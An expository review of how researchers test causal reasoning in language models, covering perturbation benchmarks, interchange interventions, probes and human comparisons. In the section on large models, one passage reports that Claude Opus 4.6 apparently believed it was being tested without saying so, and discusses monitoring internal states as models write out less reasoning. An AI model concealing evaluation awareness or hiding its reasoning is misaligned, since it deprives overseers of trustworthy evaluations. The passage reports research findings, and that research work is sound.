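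The team tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families, with 3 to about 14 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, most models were more often accurate than consistent. On a benchmark of short Python programs, the reverse was generally true. Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that the models had memorised the benchmark. But the models had to invent and reverse the changes themselves, which may be harder for a word problem than for a program. In several failures shown in the paper, the model did not reverse its own change correctly.

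Passing is weak evidence without a check on the middle answer. For the barometer, the right sequence is 0.66, then 0.13 after the rewiring, then 0.66 after the repair. A model that ignores both changes answers 0.66 three times and passes. In the standard version, the model can also see its first answer when it writes the third, so it can copy that answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this risk when the test serves as a training reward, and suggest running the three steps separately. That would prevent copying, but a tester would still need to know the right middle answer for at least some questions to catch a model that ignores every change.

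The procedure may be more useful for improving answers than for diagnosing models. Sampling until the first and third answers agreed took about four attempts on average and made most of the models more accurate on GSM8K problems with an added condition. Results on altered programs were mixed.

### A machine whose rule changes silently

In all these tests somebody announces the change, but a scientist or a mechanic usually has to discover it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) adapts a puzzle that psychologists use with children. The puzzle has five objects, A to E, and a machine that lights up when the right ones are on it. An agent adds or removes one object at a time and watches the machine. When it is ready, it names the objects that matter and says whether the machine needs all of them or any one of them.

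All three agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had only the task description. The second also had a four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify. The third had the plan and a set of monitors run by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One monitor checked whether a previously working rule had stopped working and, if so, alerted the agent that the rule seemed to have changed.

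With a fixed rule, all three agents were right every time. In the main experiment, the machine at first needed both A and B to light up. After it had lit up a set number of times, the rule changed without notice. In the easy version, C alone was enough, and in the hard version, the machine needed C, D and E together.

When the rule is fixed, as in backward blocking, each new observation narrows the possibilities, and a learner never has to discard evidence. An agent can therefore reach a correct causal model without being able to revise one. After the switch, A and B fail to light the machine, which they had lit several times before, so no single rule of the kind the agent was told about fits all its observations. The agent has to conclude that its early observations were accurate but no longer apply, and start again, even though the instructions never mentioned that a rule could change.

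The researchers divided the attempts into three groups. In the first, the agent submitted its answer before the switch, and the answer was automatically right. In the second, the agent triggered the switch but submitted without lighting the machine again, and the answer was always wrong. In the third, the agent lit the machine at least once under the new rule. The table shows each agent's 50 attempts in the hard version.

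| Agent | Stopped before the switch | Did not light it again | Lit it again, right | Lit it again, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 |
| With the plan | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 |
| With the plan and monitors | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 |

Among attempts in the last two columns, Sonnet 4.5 was right 73.3% of the time by itself, 93.9% with the plan, and 95.3% with both the plan and the monitors. In the easy version, all three agents scored 97–99% on this measure. After lighting the machine again, no agent submitted the old answer of A and B. All eight wrong answers from Sonnet 4.5 by itself named all five objects. All five together do light the machine, so the agent had given up the old rule but had not narrowed down the new one.

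Alderete and colleagues conclude that the plan improves reasoning about the new rule, while the monitors prevent agents from stopping too early. They credit the plan with 94% of the gain in accuracy. This figure depends on leaving out the second column, which they describe as attempts that ended before the agent saw any evidence of the change. But they sorted the attempts by how often the machine lit up, so that column would also include an agent that saw A and B fail and never got the machine to work again.

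If we count every attempt in which the rule had switched, the success rates are 59% for Sonnet 4.5 alone, 66% with the plan, and 89% with both the plan and the monitors. On this measure, most of the gain comes from the monitors. But it unfairly counts failures against an agent that had no reason to keep testing, so the true figures probably lie between those from the two measures.

The monitors also make the third agent's success less informative about revision, because the researchers had written the idea of a rule change into them. Sonnet 4.5 alone had no monitors and still found the new rule in 22 attempts, which is the best evidence in the study that the model itself can revise a causal rule. This result also counts against the paper's claim that the monitor's alert is necessary for adapting, which is based on the third agent never adapting without it. In another version, with four objects,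 the order in which the agent placed them also mattered, and success fell to 20% for Sonnet 4.5 alone and 30% with the plan and monitors. Revising which objects matter seems much easier than realising that a new kind of variable, such as order, matters.

### Unannounced changes and newer agents

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested similar changes on eight later models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In settings such as healthcare and finance, an agent sees cases described by several quantities and picks one of four actions. A hidden rule determines which quantities matter and in which direction. The agent can run its own test cases first. Partway through, a new quantity replaces one that mattered, and the effect of another reverses.

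On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. Without the rule change, the eight models scored 6 points higher on average, but GPT-6 Sol scored only slightly higher, so its main difficulty was learning the original rule. It may still have revised the rule poorly, because the researchers deliberately chose changes that shifted the best actions only moderately, and an agent could miss part of a change and still lose few points. They also scored how accurately each model identified what had changed, and GPT-6 Sol got 48 out of 100 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64.

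*EvoBelief* (2026) compares two agents in games with doors and keys. One relied on its prior assumptions and never revised them. It did well when the game mostly matched those assumptions but almost always failed when one hidden rule contradicted them. The other tested its rules by experiment, dropped those that failed, and did about equally well in both kinds of game.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, separate noticing a change from dealing with it. They gave seven models tasks on a computer's command line, then broke an assumption behind a successful solution, for example by making a folder read-only. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on one set of tasks and from 88.8% to 79.7% on another. In a third version, the instructions stated the change but not what to do about it. The measure of interest is

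share of the loss recovered = (disclosed − undisclosed) / (original − undisclosed)

If disclosure had raised GPT-5.5 from 74.5% to 90%, the share would be 15.5/22.5, or about 69%. Disclosure recovered a substantial part of the loss across the models, so much of the difficulty was in identifying the change. The agents had often encountered evidence of the change, but the weaker ones tended to repeat the approach that had failed. Some of the remaining loss may come from the extra work, since an agent that knows a folder is read-only still has to get around it.

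The same team found that training on altered tasks improved results on both new altered tasks and the original ones. This is useful in practice, but it makes later tests of this kind harder to interpret. A model trained on thousands of broken assumptions may have learned how to revise its representation of a computer, or it may have learned a list of things that commonly go wrong.

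## Intervening on a network's internal states

A network with a causal model of computers and a network with a long list of common faults may respond identically to every altered task they are given. The imaginary table of barometer bets satisfied a theorem about causal models, although nothing in it represented pressure. To find out whether a network has a state that represents pressure, and whether its forecasts change correctly when that state changes, researchers have to examine and alter the network's internal states.

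A network's internal state is a long list of unlabeled numbers, one for the activity of each unit. Researchers therefore need a way to match these numbers to causes and effects, and most disputes about internal tests are about this matching.

### Reading a quantity and using it

Probes, like those that read the Othello board, can show that a network's states contain information about some quantity, but the network may not use that information. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and its first layer stores them in three separate units. A probe that weights the units by 1, 1 and 0 will read a + b perfectly. Other weights will read b + c equally well, or a − b, which is useless for finding the total. The network may add all three numbers in one step without computing a + b.

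To show that a network uses an internal state, an experimenter has to change the state and see how the output changes, as Li and colleagues did with a network's representation of the Othello board. An interchange intervention replaces the state with one copied from another run of the same network. The network produces the copied values in ordinary use, although they may be unusual alongside the other values in the run that receives them.

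### Swapping part of a sum

Suppose we think that a network computes (a + b) + c, and that a certain group of units holds a + b. We run it twice:

- Base run: 2 + 3 + 4 = 9
- Source run: 6 + 1 + 5 = 12

We then repeat the base run, but halfway through we overwrite the chosen units with their values from the source run. If they hold a + b, the network should now add 7 and 4 and output 11. Other hypotheses about the units predict other outputs:

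| What the copied units supply to the rest of the network | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| a only | 13 |
| b only | 7 |
| c only | 10 |
| a + b | 11 |
| a + c | 14 |
| b + c | 8 |
| The whole total | 12 |

A second source run, 1 + 4 + 5, has the same a + b as the base run (5), so copying the units from it should leave the output at 9. If the units supplied only a, the output would drop to 8.

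An output that stays at 9 when we expected 11 is harder to interpret. The network may not compute a + b, or it may carry a second copy of the sum elsewhere, as the digit networks with a bypass do.

Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of runs and measure the interchange accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. They need to compare this share with a baseline, because random guessing gets 50% on a yes-or-no task. Units that have no effect on the output also score well if the hypothesis predicts that most of the chosen swaps will leave the output unchanged.

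Interchange accuracy is a way of testing for causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose as an account of what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. One map, τ, translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

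τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

In the example, both sides give 11. The left side means swapping the units, running the network and reading its output. The right side means setting a + b to 7 in the algorithm and adding 4.

A variable in the algorithm need not correspond to a single unit. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that checks whether two inputs are equal. One of its units is active when the first input is larger, and another is active when the second is larger. The inputs are equal when the two units have the same value, so neither unit represents equality by itself.

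In larger networks, researchers usually find the map by training it. The standard method, distributed alignment search, rotates the state into new coordinates, assigns some of these to the variable, swaps only those, and rotates back. Researchers adjust the rotation until the swaps produce the predicted outputs, leaving the network unchanged. They then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

A perfect score can still be misleading, as in the network that stores a, b and c in separate units and adds them in one step. A rotation can pick out the direction in which a + b varies. Swapping along that direction changes the first two units from 2 and 3 to 3 and 4, and the output is 11, as predicted. But another rotation would work equally well for b + c, so at that layer the network matches both (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). If the layer held only a + b and c, the second algorithm would fail,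 because b + c cannot be recovered from those two numbers. Researchers therefore learn more about how a network groups its inputs if they also test the rival groupings.

### Changing what a program means

A probe can also perform the computation that researchers hope to find in the network. Jin and Rinard developed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a network with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The programs used five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker and put down a marker. In the training text, five pairs of grids came before each program. Each pair showed a world before and after the program ran, but never the steps in between. The trained network wrote a correct program for 92.4%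 of new sets of grids.

The researchers then trained probes to predict three things after each operation the network wrote: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The best probe scored 82% on a combined measure of the three. This suggests that the network tracks the robot, but the network's state might hold only the starting grids and the operations so far, and the probe might have learned to compute the robot's movements from those.

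To distinguish between these explanations, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the operations. In one version, they swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". In another, they gave all five operations new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, meant move forward. They recalculated where the robot would have been under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the original network states. If the states held only a list of operations, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones. The table gives the scores for the robot's current state.

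| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes always did worse, which is evidence that the network's states contain something about the robot's real path, but it is hard to judge how much. Exchanging left and right mostly gives a mirror image of the real path, which a probe could easily compute from the real one, so we would expect only a small drop even if the network tracked the robot well. The other version may exaggerate the drop, because four of its five operations turn the robot, compared with two in the real language, which probably makes the robot's direction harder to predict whatever the states contain.

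The control also revealed a false positive. About a fifth of the way through training, the network responded to every set of grids with the same program, which picked up a marker nine times. Probes scored well at this stage because there was almost nothing to predict. They scored about as well when left and right were swapped, so the high scores were not evidence that the network had learned what the operations meant.

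This still tests what the states contain. Jin and Rinard did not edit the network's representation of the robot's position to see whether the network would then write a different program.

### When the map does the arithmetic

Interventions have a similar problem, because the map between network and algorithm can perform part of the computation. Suppose a network has already added a, b and c. Its state now holds the total T and the number c, and the last layer just copies T to the output. No unit holds a + b, but we can define a variable S = T − c and swap that. In the base run S is 9 − 4 = 5, and in the source run it is 12 − 5 = 7. We set S to 7, keep c at 4 and translate back into the network's own numbers, which gives T = 7 + 4 = 11. The network outputs 11, as the hypothesis predicts, and it would pass the test for every other pair of runs too, but only because we did the final addition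 ourselves when we translated S back into T.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps this kind of match is almost always possible. Any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs give different states in every layer.
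- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the second condition means that a map can recover the whole input from the state, and the third means that it can replace that state with one that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. An interchange accuracy of 100% would then give no information about how the network works.

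The researchers also found such maps in practice, even for networks that could not do the task. One task was to decide whether two yes-or-no comparisons had the same answer. With a flexible map, an untrained network reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Another task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. After training, only the two larger sizes could do the task.

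Not every match succeeded. One algorithm for the comparison task starts by copying the first input unchanged, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map was too small for it.

Researchers usually respond by restricting the map to rotations or other linear operations. In the example with T and c, swapping a single rotated coordinate cannot produce the false match. Linear maps should also be more faithful, because a layer generally begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity and can immediately use whatever a weighted sum can read. A complicated map may extract something that the network never computes.

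The results for the 410-million-parameter model support this to some extent. A flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did, but they sometimes scored higher than the model, and other researchers have found information that networks store in non-linear forms. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption in this case but admit that they can't formally justify it, and they recommend deciding case by case.

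Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar material. The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which maps to allow. Testing on unfamiliar material catches maps that have memorised their examples, but the rule S = T − c would pass because it works for any numbers.

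A third check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods of analysing networks that also give plausible explanations of untrained ones. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistical methods found "brain activity" that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The paper argues that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

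### States outside the natural range

Even with a restricted map, a swap can create a state that the network would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural states for some category fill a disc of radius r. If a swap combines the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point, the result is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest natural state. This can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the coordinates. The researchers also tested three common methods on real networks, and all three produced states outside the natural distribution.

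Such a state can confirm a false hypothesis. Suppose again that the network has finished its sum and holds the total in one unit. A second unit records a + b, but the later layers ignore it. A third unit is always zero in ordinary runs, but if it had any other value, the later layers would double that value and add the result to the output.

We now swap along a direction that combines the second and third units equally. In the earlier pair of runs, a + b is 5 in the base and 7 in the source. The swap raises both units by 1, so the second becomes 6 and the third becomes 1. The later layers double the third unit and add the resulting 2 to the old total of 9. The output is 11, which matches the expected output, and a similar match would occur for every pair. Yet the network never uses this route in ordinary runs. Restricting the map to rotations doesn't prevent this, because this swap uses a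 rotation. Grant and colleagues credit Makelov and others with demonstrating this kind of interaction in 2023.

A true hypothesis can also fail the test for a similar reason. If a network has only added numbers that total 20 or less, a swap might combine a + b = 18 with c = 15. A wrong answer would show that the network can't handle a total of 33, although it may well compute a + b in ordinary cases.

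An unnatural state may not affect the output if the later layers ignore the part of the state that has moved, or respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim a researcher is making. A change that leaves the output the same can still mislead someone who wants to describe the layers between the intervention and the output.

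Their remedy is to add a penalty while training the map, so that altered states stay closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, penalising only the directions relevant to the variable also improved results on unfamiliar cases. They present the remedy as a first step. Checking the range of each altered state would be enough to expose the false match above, because the third unit is never active in ordinary runs.

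The same objection applies to the Othello edits that produced impossible boards. But for the objection to hold, a route that the network doesn't normally use would have had to give the correct legal moves for many different boards, which seems unlikely.

### Teaching a network one mistake

In *Perturbation*, Joshua Rozner and Cory Shain trace how a single corrupted training example affects others. They define a representation by this spread of learning, so they don't need a map to find it among the network's units.

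For instance, they train a model to prefer the invented word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". They then look at the odds of "glam" over "duck" in other sentences, before and after training:

transfer = log(odds after training / odds before training)

Training usually takes one to five small adjustments, and the researchers return to the original model for each example. If the odds in another sentence rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 after training, the transfer is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. A model that represents the bird separately from the meat should show more transfer to a sentence about ducklings than to one about dinner.

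One experiment tested whether models distinguish the "-er" in "teacher" from the "-er" in "taller" by teaching RoBERTa-large to drop the ending from one such word and measuring the effect on others. Average transfer between words of the same type was 1.73, meaning the odds of the mistake rose more than fivefold. Between the two types it was 0.003, practically zero. In an untrained copy of the model, the mistake also spread, but mainly between words that shared a piece of spelling, regardless of type.

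The second experiment used 20 nouns with several meanings, such as "square", which can mean a shape or a place in a town. A score measured how well transfer separated the meanings, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.87, and untrained copies scored between 0.50 and 0.56.

The third experiment concerned sentences such as "I know who the man liked", in which "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". Rozner and Shain taught Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, to continue this sentence with "him", which is a mistake. They then measured the effect on other constructions with a missing object and, as a control, on nearly identical sentences without one, such as "I know that the man liked him". Early in Pythia's original training, the mistake spread about equally to both kinds of sentence. By step 2,000 it had begun to spread more to sentences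 with a missing object, and by the end of training the difference was large. The method otherwise had little effect on Pythia, and the model's average uncertainty about ordinary text rose from 23.58 to 23.60 on a standard measure.

These results are good evidence that the models reuse grammatical categories, because the controls share most of their words with the test sentences. The method's main weaknesses for our purposes are that it doesn't show where a representation is or how to edit it, and that Rozner and Shain have so far applied it only to English words and grammar. They suggest it would also work for common-sense knowledge.

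A perturbation test for causal structure would need examples for which association and causation predict different patterns of transfer. For instance, one could teach a model a single false example in which a barometer's needle rises as the pressure falls. If the model represents the needle as an effect of pressure, this should change its answers about what a low needle indicates, but not its answers about how pressure affects storms. If the model has only associations between needles, pressure and storms, its answers about all three might change.

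### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network's internal organisation can matter even when its outputs are perfect. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. The researchers can also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture.

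The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of random variations. The second has the same arrangement of layers, but the researchers started it with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture of a skull. The two pictures look identical.

In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear in early layers, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some weights changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern.

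Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores a single fact, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations in both large and small models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) relates the hypothesis to models that are observationally equivalent but behave differently under intervention.

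One objection is that the trained network may be orderly in other coordinates, such as combinations of units. The researchers looked for such combinations and also changed weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the Picbreeder network still changed in meaningful ways.

The experiment shows that two networks can have the same outputs and respond very differently to changes in their weights. No test that varied only the pixel could have told them apart. The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary training in general, because the trained network had to reproduce only one picture. Once every pixel was right, representing the skull's symmetry would not have reduced its error. If it had to draw thousands of different skulls, a shared rule for symmetry might be the easiest solution. Kumar and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it for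 future work.

The comparison also favours Picbreeder because varying the weights tests something close to what its process selected for. Users chose among pictures made by randomly changing a network, so families of networks that produced attractive variations were more likely to survive.

Language models provide even less evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but it answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. This suggests that it did not use the same procedure for both questions. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly, but its answers don't show whether it had acquired a single procedure for addition or just enough separate ones.

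Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most units in modern networks are understandable with better tools. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90% of the unit responses he examined in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job. thezvi considers the work important but warns against comparing this figure directly with much lower earlier ones. If the estimate is right, it is evidence against widespread entanglement. It is weaker evidence against fracture, because a model could have separate units for adding pencils and adding chickens, each with a clear job.

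### Large models at the end of 2026

Interchange interventions work best when researchers can write down the algorithm they expect to find. They can do this for a sum or a sentence with two names, but they have no such description of how a leading language model answers most causal questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

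One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. This also matters for causal tests, because a tester who reads a model's written steps may miss some of the reasoning that led to its answer.

Researchers have made progress in translating internal states into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe a state in text and another to reconstruct the state from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these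 findings with other methods, which is necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Lindsey argues that inspecting models' internal states directly to monitor them is becoming more urgent, because models may write out less of their reasoning.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, is based on how a model's later activity would respond to small changes in its state. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

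Such tools could suggest which state to swap in a large model. In the barometer example, a tester might look for a state that seems to stand for low pressure, copy it into a run about a high-pressure day, and check whether the forecasts change as a causal model predicts.

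## Comparing language models with people on the same altered problems

Researchers often conclude from a failed perturbation test that a language model lacks the causal understanding people have, which assumes that people would pass the same test. In *Caliper*, for example, models did worse when symbols replaced the familiar names in causal questions. That result would mean something different if people did worse by the same amount. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people's reasoning depends heavily on what a problem is about.

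### Cards, drinks and believable conclusions

In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that every card with a D has a 3 on the other side. To check the rule, we have to turn over D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break it. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7.

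In another version of the task, each card stands for a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The logic is the same as in the abstract version, but many more people choose correctly. Psychologists call such differences content effects. Familiar stories don't always help, and training doesn't remove the difficulty, since academic mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time. Beliefs also affect how people judge arguments. In one experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

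*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared people with several language models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, on new problems of these kinds. People and models generally did better on the arguments and the card puzzles when the content supported the right answer. But the larger models beat people on the card puzzles and made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards named in the rule, while the models more often included a card the rule did not apply to, such as F. In signature testing, this difference would count as evidence of different processes, although the models' errors also depended somewhat on the scoring method.

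### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, extended the comparison to everyday causes and effects. They wrote 433 short questions, most of them about a character called Ali, and gave them to people and to 46 language models. Each question has a blank, and the person or model picks the more likely of two ways to fill it. The 11 categories include whether an object breaks or gets wet, and where a landmark is after Ali turns around.

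Some questions differ by a single word that changes the right answer. The scenarios also come in two forms, one with the outcome missing and one with the cause missing. In this example, Ali turns on the stove:

| The question states | The reader chooses | Right answer | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is on the stove | Warmer or colder | Warmer | 85% |
| The soup is on the table | Warmer or colder | Colder | 31% |
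| The soup gets warmer | Stove or table | Stove | 100% |
| The soup gets colder | Stove or table | Table | 95% |

Simply associating stoves with heat gives the right answer to every question except the second, which is also the one people got wrong. But only about 18 people answered each question, so the results for single questions are rough.

Overall, 142 people averaged 71%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Gemma-4-12b, a much smaller model from Google, averaged 61%, but it had difficulty with the same kinds of question as people did. The table shows eight of the categories. The last column gives the model's internal score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative number means that the wrong option scored higher.

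| Kind of question | People | Gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| Distant landmark, "in front of" or "behind" | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| Nearby object, "in front of" or "behind" | 67% | 1.3 |
| Distant landmark, compass directions | 64% | −2.5 |
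| Nearby object, compass directions | 58% | −7.3 |

The correlation between people and the model was 0.89 across 22 averages, one for each category and form of question. Averaging hides much of the disagreement about single questions. In a second set of 96 questions, where only one noun varied within each scenario, the correlation was 0.40. In that set, 79% of people correctly answered that coffee left on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave this answer for stew.

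Two systems can also have difficulty with the same questions for different reasons. DeepSeek-R1 answered most questions correctly but wrote longer reasoning on the ones that people more often got wrong. Some questions may take more work for any system.

Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that Chicago evokes an outdoor scene with compass directions, while a painting evokes a room. This would explain why people realise more often with a city than with a painting that it stays to the north when Ali turns around. By the same reasoning, "in front of" and "behind" should be easier with nearby objects. But the results show that people did better with distant landmarks on those problems too, though the paper's discussion states the opposite.

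### Mistakes that people repeat

People answering questions online for money may not be paying attention. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore tested a second group of 70 people (49 according to the methods section) and later repeated the questions that participants had answered wrongly. Participants tended to make the same mistakes again, and some defended them in writing. Their scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.60.

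The paper also reports that a first mistake raised the odds of a second one on the same question by a factor of about 3.8. Calculating this requires a comparison with questions that people first answered correctly, but the paper describes repeating only the ones they got wrong, so the figure is hard to assess. The stew question is simpler evidence against inattention, because people almost never got it right, and guessing would have made them right about half the time.

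Repeated mistakes rule out random lapses, but someone who misreads a question once will probably misread it again.

### Switching off parts of the model

To find out why the models resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads (which they sometimes call neurons), the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. For each question, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and therefore the right answer, for instance by replacing "north" with "south". They wrote three more that changed only an irrelevant noun, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.

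They then used a form of interchange intervention, copying one head's activity from an altered question into the original and measuring how much the model's preference changed. A head is content-sensitive if changing the noun has more effect, and structure-sensitive if changing the relation does. To cover 15 models, they approximated these effects instead of running every swap.

Next they switched off increasing numbers of heads of each kind. In Gemma-4-12b, the correlation with people's accuracy was on average about 0.2 lower without the content-sensitive heads than without the structure-sensitive heads or a random selection of heads. Across the 15 models, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because the models match patterns, responding to the whole situation instead of applying a rule that works for any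 object. They think people also rely heavily on pattern matching, but don't deny that people and models can also represent abstract causal structure.

A correlation can miss a mechanism that helps equally with every kind of question. Suppose that structure-sensitive heads add 10 points to a model's accuracy on each of three kinds. Switching them off would lower its scores from 90, 80 and 70 to 80, 70 and 60, but the correlation with people's scores would stay the same. Accuracy is therefore a useful second check. Across the 15 models, switching off content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than switching off structure-sensitive ones, which supports the paper's conclusion.

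The comparison with removing random heads does not rule out general damage, because the researchers did not match the random heads by layer. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may damage the information that all later layers receive. Removing random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

Results from language models are also only indirect evidence about people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce human answers without sharing the mechanism behind them. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility for content effects in logic. They also suggest that people and models might independently learn to rely on content, because most situations they encounter are believable and doing so usually helps.

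### Less like people at the top

The highest-scoring models matched people's pattern less closely because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. Part of this difference comes from the measurement, since a model that gets 90% of the questions right has few errors to compare with people's, and the researchers scored these models' answers only as right or wrong.

Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the best models have learned to choose abstractions that suit the task, rather than forming more abstract representations in general. They acknowledge that they couldn't inspect these models to check. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so somebody with enough computing power could repeat the analysis on it. For now, the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from mid-sized open models that had to answer immediately.

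### What performance can hide

People and models might both have a sound causal model but be kept from using it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. The same infants stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

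Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce human speech sounds, so researchers taught one sign language. He learned some words but not the grammar, which was much stronger evidence of a missing ability than his failure to speak.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one comparison, they asked the models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. Comparing probabilities generally gave better results. In three of the four kinds of task they studied, the gap in results between the easier and harder methods was significantly larger for smaller models. A perturbation that also makes a question's format more awkward can therefore make a small model look less capable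 than it is.

Studdiford and Lupyan reduced this problem by reading the open models' scores for the two options directly, but those models had no chance to reason first. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one question, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars" as the answer, but after more it correctly preferred "glow sticks", so its initial mistake came from too little processing rather than missing knowledge.

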